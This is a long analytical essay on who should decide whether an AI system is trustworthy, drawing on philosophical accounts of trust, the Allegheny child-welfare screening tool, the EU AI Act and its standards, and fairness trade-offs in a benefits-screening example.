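# Whose viewpoint should determine whether an AI system is trustworthy

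## What trust and trustworthiness mean when the trusted thing is an AI system

Governments, companies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence systems that deserve people's trust. The term became popular after December 2018, when an expert group advising the European Commission published a first draft of its ethics guidelines. According to *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022), the United States, China and the European Union were all building policy or legislation on it by 2022. In practice, the label usually means that experts have checked a system against a list of general principles, such as fairness, transparency and robustness, and found that it meets them. Critics object that trust is a relationship between particular people and particular parties, so nobody can decide whether a system deserves trust without asking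 whose trust is meant. They think the people a system affects should help set the standard or set it themselves.

### One screening tool and the people around it

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline ("screeners") use it when they decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. State law already requires an investigation of every report of abuse. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe the mechanism. The tool combines birth records with records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county systems. For each child in the household it estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will remove the child from home within two years.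 The screener sees only the highest result, as a number from 1 to 20. If that number is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under, a "High Risk Protocol" notice appears in its place. Investigation then becomes the default, and a screener who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval. (The county has changed the exact cut-offs over time.)

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool, and their study takes a developer's viewpoint by testing whether decisions improved after the tool was introduced. The study covers about 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. These estimates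 depend on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, which the earlier data support.

The agency that bought the tool has to defend it in public. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page lists a competitive procurement, two outside evaluations and an ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The page stresses that the score supports professional judgment and does not replace it. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, has said that staff make some 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA, a US criminal justice association.

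A child welfare screener handling a call has hundreds of data fields that are hard to use systematically, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains. A tool that produces a single score could help, if the score is relevant to the call. Research summarised in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that screeners received very little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and made a collaborative "game" of learning more about it. The tool also predicts a child's removal from home, whereas screeners were weighing the family's circumstances, according to work cited in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). Even a perfectly accurate score might therefore not help with the screener's decision.

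The parent neither chose the tool nor uses it. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores. Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, planned to share them, and a manager there told the AP that withholding them would be unethical (Medical Xpress, 2022). *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses of such tools. But a parent under investigation needs to know whether the county will treat their family fairly and whether anyone will correct a mistake, and they can't learn either from a county-wide average.

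### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on something means planning on it to work as expected. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose definition many others use, points out that people rely even on things they are unsure of when they have no better option. Most philosophers hold that trust requires more than reliance, but they disagree about what else it requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry gives three conditions for trust. First, the truster accepts some vulnerability, because the trusted party has discretion and might misuse it. Someone who removes that discretion by constant monitoring has, past a certain point, stopped trusting. Second, the truster relies on the other party to be competent at the task. Third, the truster relies on it to be willing to do the task, and this condition is the hardest to apply to machines.

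People seldom trust anyone completely. Usually, A trusts B to do X: I might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. In Allegheny County, X depends on who is doing the trusting. The director trusts the developers to supply a model that can withstand outside review. The screener needs them to supply a number that helps with the current call. The parent has to trust the county to judge the family fairly. The question "Is the tool trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete until someone says what for. Whether it must also specify "to whom" is disputed. The Stanford entry uses "trustworthy" in a thin sense, where a party is trustworthy *for me* if I can trust it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) instead treats trustworthiness as a property that makes sense without mentioning anyone who trusts.

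In 1986, Annette Baier proposed the best-known test for telling trust from reliance. Baier wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had Kant slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have complained of betrayal. An alarm clock that fails to ring likewise disappoints its owner without betraying them. Baier's explanation was that trust counts on the other party's goodwill. This explanation is less widely accepted than the test, because people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

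Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead of goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work and lets a friend finish it. At first the friend only relies on the leftovers. If the two have come to an understanding about eating together, the friend trusts the colleague and may fairly feel betrayed if left hungry. Hawley's account suits public bodies better than Baier's goodwill account, because a county department can make a commitment whether or not it feels anything.

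Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can exist without the other. Philosophers distinguish *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, which is placed in a party that deserves it. A parent who trusts Allegheny County without having seen a score may be right about the county but has little evidence. If an official gives another parent a convincing but false account of the tool, that parent has decent evidence but is wrong. A campaign can therefore raise public trust in a system whether or not the system merits it, and distrust can be the correct response, as *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* also points out.

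### Whether anyone can trust software

The European expert group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, called the idea of trustworthy technology "conceptual nonsense" because he thought only humans could be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) bases the objection on five components of trust: confidence that the other party will act, belief in its competence, vulnerability to it, the possibility of betrayal, and some view of its motive. People can be confident in software and think it competent, and they are vulnerable to it even if they never chose to give it a task. But Ryan argues that software cannot betray them and has no motive of the right kind. If trust means counting on goodwill, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone depends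 on it, and current software feels nothing. Trust might instead mean counting on a moral commitment, but then the trusted party must be a fit target for blame when it fails, which software is not.

The "rational" account of trust allows for trust in software, because it treats trust as only a prediction that the other party will perform, whatever its reasons. Ryan replies that this is merely reliance, and borrows an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour well enough, yet it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also worries that, in practice, talk of trustworthy machines shifts responsibility away from people. A carmaker, for example, should not be able to escape responsibility for a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy. Ryan would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with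 "reliable AI".

A common objection to the betrayal test appeals to ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, and *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to commentators, objects that the test makes all such talk mistaken. I do not think this carries much weight. As Zanotti and colleagues concede, everyday English uses "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably, so usage can hardly settle whether people trust their cars or merely rely on them. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a more substantial account, which *Beyond the algorithm* sets out. On their view, trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an artefact acquires obligations from its designers' intentions and its record of successful performance. The difficulty is whether a tool can have obligations at all, as opposed to specifications.

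In reply, Freiman largely concedes the point, accepting that misplaced trust leads to misplaced responsibility. But Freiman expects the term to survive because it is already so widely used, and thinks correcting everyone who uses it would waste scarce effort. Freiman wants scholars of trust to study power instead, asking who shapes these systems, which communities have had no say, and what their distrust reveals.

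Zanotti and colleagues defend the concept of trustworthy AI, arguing that "reliable" does not cover all that people want from an AI system. In the European guidelines, technical robustness is one of seven requirements, alongside others such as privacy, human oversight and non-discrimination. A program that detects skin cancer may do very well in testing yet perform worse on dark skin, because the training images included too little of it, and doctors may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose a separate notion of human–AI trust, which shares a core with trust between people. In both, reliability is necessary but not enough, and something ethical must give the vulnerable party a further guarantee. That guarantee comes from goodwill or moral obligation between people, and from features such as fairness and transparency with AI. Since this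 account does not attribute motives to software, Metzinger's charge no longer applies.

This argument shows that accuracy in testing is too low a bar, but it is less convincing about who or what must supply the rest. People chose the training images and decided how much opacity to accept, so the guarantee looks like one that people give and can break. Ryan could accept every requirement on the European list as a demand on developers and operators. The skin cancer case is also a problem for the term "reliable AI". The program is more reliable for some patients than for others, so replacing "trust" with "reliability" still leaves open the question of for whom it is reliable.

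Ryan's argument covers narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and newer systems complicate it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) describes developers taking opposite approaches. Anthropic writes about its language model Claude much as if it were a person, and so as something people might trust. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be safe because it has no agency, which makes it a tool. The paper takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person. It argues only for consistency: a developer whose safety case depends on preventing agency cannot also base it on the system's honesty, since honesty presupposes a party that others can trust. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2023) predicts that people will mistake AI services for friends and that the corporations controlling those services will exploit the mistake. These concerns do not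 apply to the Allegheny tool, which nobody mistakes for a friend.

Whether Ryan or Zanotti and colleagues are right about tools of that sort, the question of whose viewpoint should count remains. Ryan does not deny that people can trust the organisations behind a system, and wants the field to concentrate on whether those organisations deserve it. A county department can make promises to parents and break them, so it clearly passes Baier's test for something that can be trusted. If Ryan is right, the dispute is about whose view of the department should count: that of the developers it hired, the evaluators it paid, the screeners it employs or the families it investigates. If Zanotti and colleagues are right, someone still has to say what fairness and transparency require of a particular system.

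### Four worldviews and three decisions

The disagreement extends well beyond philosophy. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, argue that "trustworthy AI" has no agreed definition because people bring different theories of knowledge to it. They sort the discussion into four worldviews:

- Technocratic: trust is a matter of measurement.
- Relational: trust rests on agency and a social contract.
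- Critical: the issue is trust versus power.
- Pragmatic: trust comes from "pedestrian verification", roughly, everyday checking.

*The epistemologies of trust* calls trust a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups share but understand differently. Its evidence is modest, since it draws on a discussion among institute leaders at a single university. But *Between map and maze*, a review of research on AI in healthcare, found a comparable split: 66 of its 82 papers left out the social and technical system around the software, and the other 16 treated trust as a relationship or a process. Even a relational view can leave people out. Alexa Alice Joubin, the second author of the four-worldviews paper, describes trust as a dynamic between the user and the application, according to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026). In Allegheny County the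 user is the screener, so this description omits the parent.

With no shared definition to appeal to, it helps to split the question of whose viewpoint should determine trustworthiness into three decisions:

- setting the criteria of trustworthiness;
- judging whether a system meets them;
- deciding whether anyone uses the system.

In Allegheny County, the department chose the tool's purpose, outside academics and consultants assessed the tool, and the department put it into service. The county also lists "community engagement" among the steps before launch, which could mean anything from a public meeting to a veto. The same people need not set the criteria, test the tool and decide whether to use it. Parents could set the criteria and leave the testing to statisticians, or experts could do both while residents vote on whether the county uses the tool.

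## The case for general principles applied by experts

Under a list of principles, experts make the first two of these decisions. A panel of specialists writes the requirements any AI system must meet to be trustworthy, and developers, auditors or officials judge each system against them. The organisation that wants the system then decides whether to use it, within any legal limits.

### The main lists and their authors

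The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group's first draft drew more than 500 comments, and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* followed in April 2019. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, the guidelines work down from the abstract to the practical. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, derive ethical principles from that definition, turn the principles into requirements, and attach methods for assessing each one. The seven requirements are that:

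- people keep the ability to make their own choices and to oversee the system;
- the system is safe and technically robust;
- it protects privacy and handles data responsibly;
- it is transparent about how it works;
- it treats people fairly and does not discriminate;
- it is good for society and the environment;
- someone is accountable for it and its results.

In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment list, ALTAI, after about 350 organisations and individuals had tested an earlier version. Both documents are still voluntary in late 2026, although the EU's AI Act builds on them.

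The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities had advised on them. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Governments revised them in May 2024. The principles are not binding, but other rule-makers borrow from them, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

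In the United States, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a risk framework for AI. NIST published it in January 2023 after 18 months of workshops and public drafts, with input from more than 240 organisations. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, much like the European ones, and organises the work of achieving them into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies may choose whether to use it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Elected politicians can therefore still change a framework that experts drafted.

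Lists of principles for trustworthy AI overlap heavily. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Britain's academic network for responsible AI, finds similar core values in the EU, OECD and UK approaches. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, cite an analysis of 36 sets of AI principles that found eight shared themes. This agreement suggests that the lists reflect more than a single committee's preferences, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the people who draft these documents read one another's work.

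All three lists include some consultation with affected people. The European guidelines advise developers to consult them throughout a system's life, and ALTAI includes a question about whether the developer consulted affected communities on the right definition of fairness. NIST's framework recommends consulting them "as necessary", according to the organisation's own tolerance for risk. A developer can skip these consultations and still claim to have followed the list.

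### One requirement from principle to signature

Suppose a company builds a tool that flags applications for disability benefit as probably ineligible, so that an official looks at them more closely. The company wants to show that the tool meets the European requirement of non-discrimination.

ALTAI gives it questions to answer. Does the company have a procedure for avoiding unfair bias? Does its data represent the people the tool will assess? Did it consider several definitions of fairness, and did it measure the one it chose? To answer the last of these, the company has to replace the word "fairness" with an indicator, meaning something it can count. It then runs the tool on past applications whose correct outcome it already knows. Here are invented results for two groups of applicants:

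| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually ineligible | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged by the tool | 320 | 160 |
| Flagged and actually ineligible | 160 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of ineligible applicants caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of eligible applicants wrongly flagged | 20% | 8.9% |

The tool passes if the indicator is the share of flags that are correct, since it treats both groups alike on that measure, but it probably fails if the indicator is the share of eligible people wrongly flagged, which is more than twice as high for Group A. The company must also decide how large a gap it will tolerate. Statisticians can calculate every figure in the table and still not know which one to use as the measure of non-discrimination.

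Even this simple test needs sensitive data, because the company has to know who belongs to which group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit access to the data, withhold it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

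With ALTAI, the company chooses who then signs the assessment. Under the AI Act, the company will have to document its tests, assess whether the tool conforms to the law, sign a declaration that it does, and attach the CE mark that products need for sale in the EU. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, check some kinds of system, but among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, they currently check only biometric systems. The company that built the benefits tool would therefore choose the indicator, run the test and sign the declaration itself.

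### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, inform the organisations that use them, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

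artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows that public authorities must also assess how most kinds of high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before first using them. Private firms that provide public services have the same duty. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, says the duty also covers companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices. The assessment must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them.

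The authority does not have to involve those groups. The Act's preamble, which is not binding, suggests only that authorities "could" bring in their representatives where appropriate. People gain firmer rights once the system is running. An organisation that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them, and they can demand an explanation of many such decisions and complain to a regulator. An applicant for disability benefit can therefore challenge what the tool did in their case, but has no right to a say in whether the authority adopts it.

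Most of this is still to come. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their makers change the design significantly, though the 2024 Act requires those that public authorities use to comply by August 2030.

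### Who writes the technical standards

The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". This means that an authority that thinks the company's system breaks the law has to prove it.

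A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, drafts these documents. Experts apply to join through their national standards body, and the Council of the EU reports that organisations from more than 20 countries take part. Some represent the public in a broad sense. The European consumer body ANEC contributed to the first finished standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

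Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings made public. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that it monitors the drafting closely and reviews every standard before citing it. Its officials attend the committee as non-voting observers. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. But the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and in its reply it described standard-setting as a private, "market driven" activity. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a few large companies dominate the drafting.

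Delays have also reduced the opportunity to comment. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well at its public enquiry can skip the formal vote. The drafters then address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, after publication.

One standard, on quality management, is complete. It covers the procedures a company follows rather than the behaviour of any particular system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as applicable since 14 October. Others are much further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page gives May 2027 as the publication date for the standard on logging, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*,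 a Luxembourg government list, shows the standard on measuring and managing bias as still in development. Applicants will never hear of the committee drafting that standard, but its membership matters a good deal to them because the standard could influence which row of the benefits table companies test.

### What common rules and expert testing can protect

Defenders of principle lists can accept much of this criticism of the process and still favor general standards. They can argue first that such standards protect rights. Suppose that most residents of a town trust a camera system that wrongly identifies members of a small minority as suspects. If trustworthiness depended on what the community thought, the majority could take away the minority's protection. The European guidelines prevent this by treating some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off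 exists, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act shows how a legal floor of this kind works. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if the users of such an app and everyone in their town approve of it, only the person in the picture can give permission. This general rule gives the affected individual more power than a local consultation would, because no majority can overrule a refusal.

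Common rules also make systems comparable. A benefits agency choosing between two tools needs both suppliers to have measured errors in the same way, and a regulator needs a fixed requirement to enforce. Neither needs to reduce trustworthiness to a single score, which raises its own problems. Without legal rules, developers can pick whichever definition of trustworthy AI best suits their commercial interests, a practice Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) call "framework shopping" in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. Locally negotiated standards could let a company do something similar by looking for the least demanding community.

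Some faults appear only when someone examines thousands of cases together. An applicant in Group A knows that the tool flagged them but cannot tell that it wrongly flags their group at more than twice the rate of Group B. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a real case in *Science* in 2019. US health systems were choosing patients for extra care with software that estimated how ill patients were from what their care was expected to cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Patients it passed over would not have known they had reason to complain. Correcting the fault would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

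This is strong evidence that affected people need technical testers, but weaker evidence about who should direct the testers. The mistake was treating cost as a measure of need, and someone who had struggled to get care could have questioned that choice without any data.

### The argument from misplaced trust

People sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it. Duenser and Douglas call this overtrust, where the user believes the technology can do more than it can and may keep using it when it is unsafe. If a system counted as trustworthy whenever the people around it trusted it, overtrust would be impossible by definition. Trustworthiness must therefore depend on some standard other than whether people trust the system, and expert testing offers one.

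Research that Laux and colleagues review suggests that such mistakes are easy to produce. In a Japanese experiment by Naomi Aoki, more people trusted a nursing-care plan prepared with AI if they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues note that this assurance could raise trust even when the human has little or no effect on the result. They also cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm provoked less outrage than discrimination by a person. A reassured public may therefore tolerate treatment from an algorithm that it would have resisted from an official.

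Openness does not reliably correct people's attitudes either. When the UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the extra information seems only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Whether or not that mistrust was justified, a rise or fall in public trust is weak evidence of whether the people being trusted have changed their behaviour.

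None of this means that experts must set the criteria. Someone who thinks affected people should decide can hold that they should do so after considering the test results, rather than on first impressions. People who rely on experts can also misplace their trust, since experts may be wrong or paid by the company they assess. Laux and colleagues add that groups that have historically faced discrimination can have good reason to distrust credentials that others accept. This is close to the objection that experts themselves see from a privileged position.

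### Whether meeting a list earns trust

*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) argues that the lists of principles name fairness, accountability and transparency without explaining why a system with those qualities deserves trust. *The trustification of AI* (Bareis, 2024) makes a related criticism of the EU, whose framework never defines trust. It calls the EU's account "slightly circular" because AI counts as trustworthy for having gone through procedures that the EU presents as trustworthy.

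Purves and colleagues propose their own account, on which a system that helps decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a penalty deserves trust if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. Supporters of lists can adopt this account, because robustness is part of competence, non-discrimination is one way of responding to the right facts, and transparency supplies the evidence. The objection then gives the lists a better foundation without changing most of their contents.

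But the second condition makes it hard to leave everything to experts, because they may miss morally important facts. Someone with multiple sclerosis who applies for disability benefit may walk without help on Monday and be unable to stand on Thursday. A tool that judges that person by Monday's assessment alone is responding to the wrong fact, even if its records are accurate. A general list of morally important facts does not include this variation, and people who live with the illness are more likely than a software engineer to think of it.

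Duenser and Douglas found a different gap, between meeting a principle and winning trust. They examined 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with AI principles. Of these, 108 dealt with transparency and explainability, and many assumed that explanations would build trust. In some studies, explanations made people more willing to trust, but in others, transparency lowered trust. This finding weakens the claim, common in policy documents, that trustworthy AI will lead the public to adopt AI. The claim that a transparent system *deserves* more trust is unaffected, because a system may lose trust by openly revealing its weaknesses.

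In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel worries that "trustworthy AI" shifts attention to the system, whereas earlier debates about privacy and online platforms concerned trust in companies. Regulators gain something they can standardise and audit, but they lose sight of the company's power and of how exposed other people are to it. The new quality management standard partly answers this concern because it applies to the organisation that supplies the AI, but it still concerns the supplier's internal procedures. A benefits claimant is vulnerable mainly because they depend on an agency that they cannot leave for a competitor, and auditing the supplier will not change that.

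### Acceptable to whom

Laux and colleagues object to the AI Act itself. They argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal treated "trustworthy" as meaning "carrying acceptable risks" and left developers to judge which risks were acceptable. The proposal gave no defined role to the people a system makes decisions about. Laux and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness can't be settled before a product goes on sale, and has to be established and maintained over time through repeated checks and institutions that are accountable for failures.

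Laux and colleagues also doubted that outside assessors would solve the problem. Notified bodies charge fees, and the proposal let developers choose which one to hire, so an assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. There was also little evidence that the Act would make Europeans trust AI in public services, since none of the empirical studies they reviewed had participants from the EU.

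One reply is that any law on a risky technology needs a threshold. No benefits tool will be free of error, so somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes risk categories and the CE mark as stand-ins for trustworthiness within a division of labour. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, just as they cannot inspect a lift, so they rely on a mark that public authorities supervise.

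The comparison with lifts works better for some harms than for others. Nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a lift failing, but people disagree about whether it is acceptable to wrongly flag one eligible applicant in five in order to catch more ineligible ones. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) treats such questions as matters of social and cultural judgment, and argues that these judgments will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people making them have legitimate authority. A software supplier has the technical knowledge to estimate the error rate, but no obvious authority to decide on the public's behalf that the rate is good enough.

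The final Act answers part of the objection. It added the assessment of fundamental rights and the right to an explanation, and it requires suppliers to keep monitoring their systems after sale. But it kept the central provision. Article 9 still requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" and does not specify who makes that judgment. For the benefits tool, the supplier will make it, with no outside assessor. Laux and colleagues are therefore largely right about who decides, even though they were writing about an earlier text.

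### When principles conflict

A list of principles gives its users no guidance on what to do when they cannot satisfy every item. RAi UK notes that making a system more transparent can reduce its performance. Bareis objects that listing values makes it seem as though each could be handled separately, which hides the tensions between them. Duenser and Douglas ask whether a system must follow every principle to be trusted or only some, and which matter most.

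Conflict can arise even inside a single principle, as in the benefits example, where the unequal rate of false flags is no accident of the invented numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is ineligible, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *c* the share of ineligible applicants that the tool catches. The share of eligible applicants whom it wrongly flags is then:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

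The tool has the same *v* and *c* for both groups, so any difference in *p* must produce a difference in false flags. Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out this relationship in 2017, in work on software that predicts reoffending. No engineer can remove the conflict while the tool makes mistakes and the groups differ in *p*, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

Supporters of expert lists can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that affected people disagree too, so giving them the choice would not end the conflict. Eligible applicants in Group A have good reason to want equal rates of false flags. Achieving that might mean flagging more eligible people in Group B, or missing more ineligible applicants, which would cost everyone who pays for the scheme. The European guidelines require developers to give reasons for their trade-offs, document them and answer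 for them, which at least lets others see and dispute the choice.

That answer justifies having a procedure for ranking principles, but not having technical experts do the ranking. Experts know the downsides of each option and whom it would hurt, but a legislature, a court or a panel of applicants could use that information just as well.

In 2025 Karim Lekadir and colleagues published FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, in the *BMJ*. Over two years, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 recommended practices. One practice is to engage stakeholders, including patients, continuously from a tool's design through to its use. The experts evidently did not think that their own agreement, however international, could replace the knowledge of people in a particular clinic.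 But the guideline is voluntary and gives patients no power to block a tool, so a developer can consult them, record their objections and proceed anyway.

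## The case that a system is trustworthy only to someone

The FUTURE-AI guideline, like the European and American lists, gives a single verdict on a tool for everyone. On the *relational account*, such a verdict is incomplete because trustworthiness holds between a trusted party and a particular truster. A benefits agency could be trustworthy to a taxpayer but not to an applicant. Philosophers developed this idea mainly for people and scientific institutions, so it needs some adjustment to apply to software.

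### Trustworthy in general or to someone in particular

The thin sense of the word, trustworthy *for me*, already includes a truster. Nancy Potter calls this "specific trustworthiness" because it belongs to particular relationships, and contrasts it with "full trustworthiness", a virtue that someone shows toward everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fully trustworthy person takes care of whatever others entrust to them, without neglecting it or overdoing it. In *How Can I Be Trusted?* (2002), Potter also argues that relations of trust always involve power, and that trust is as much about taking responsibility as about taking risks.

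Principle lists aim at something like full trustworthiness, which a system would have in every relationship. The philosopher Karen Jones doubts that even people can have it. Being trustworthy to one person can require letting another down, because the two may count on someone for incompatible things. Honesty doesn't conflict with itself in this way, since it never requires a lie, even though justice can. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones gives the example of a spy who can be trustworthy to a liberation army only by betraying the genocidal regime the spy has infiltrated. Allegheny County's hotline staff face a milder version of this conflict when a child may be counting on the county to step in and a parent is counting on it to stay away unless it has good cause. If the evidence is unclear, the county may have to fail one of them.

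Potter could reply that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense. But Jones suspects that full trustworthiness is also a specific kind. Potter ties it to egalitarian values, so it may describe what makes someone trustworthy to people who share those values.

Jones's own definition relates two parties and a domain. B is trustworthy to A in a domain if B is competent in it and would treat A's counting on B there as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, but something more urgent can do so. Friendship or professional conscience can lead someone to respond this way, so Jones does not require the goodwill that Baier did. Fear and self-interest do not qualify as motives. Jones takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant and an army officer profit together from army funds. The merchant is dependable as long as the arrangement pays.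 When the officer's posting ends, the merchant keeps the money and denies that the arrangement existed.

Jones also thinks people need "rich" trustworthiness in addition to this basic kind. It includes reliably showing others what they can count on you for, which takes some knowledge of what they would accept as a sign. An ethical analysis by university researchers may reassure a county director but not a parent who has never heard of the researchers.

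### Reasonable distrust of a true claim

The philosopher Naomi Scheman considers people who depend on institutions that have treated them badly. In *Reply to Louise Antony*, Scheman (2013) argues that good inquiry must produce beliefs that are probably true and that a wide range of other people can rationally accept. On this view, an institution's findings are objective only if the institution deserves the trust of people outside it.

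Scheman uses the story of the boy who cried wolf. The boy's last alarm may be sincere and correct, but the townspeople would be irrational to believe it. Scheman argues that many people have the same relationship to even the best Western science, because the institutions behind it have a record of arrogance, deceit and exploitation. The townspeople can look for the wolf themselves or appoint a better sentry, but people in a subordinate position often cannot check an institution's claims or replace the institution. A parent whose family has suffered at the hands of child welfare agencies could therefore reasonably reject a sound evaluation of the Allegheny tool, and could lose out as a result.

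Louise Antony regards this as a political problem rather than one about knowledge. She thinks that scientific methods tend to lead anyone to the truth, and that we need to change how powerful people use them and who has access to them. Scheman replies that exclusion also damages the results, because researchers lose the criticism and knowledge of the people they exclude.

Antony's objection exposes a gap in the argument. The wolf is there whether or not anyone has reason to believe the boy, so the story shows only that *justified trust* depends on a person's history with an institution, not that trustworthiness does. Jones's idea of rich trustworthiness partly answers the objection, since an institution that can no longer reassure a group lacks something it needs to be fully useful to them. Scheman holds the institution responsible for repairing trust, which means making its case to people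 with good reason to doubt it. *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms* adds that marginalised communities suffer an injustice when researchers work in isolation from them and the conditions for responsible trust never develop.

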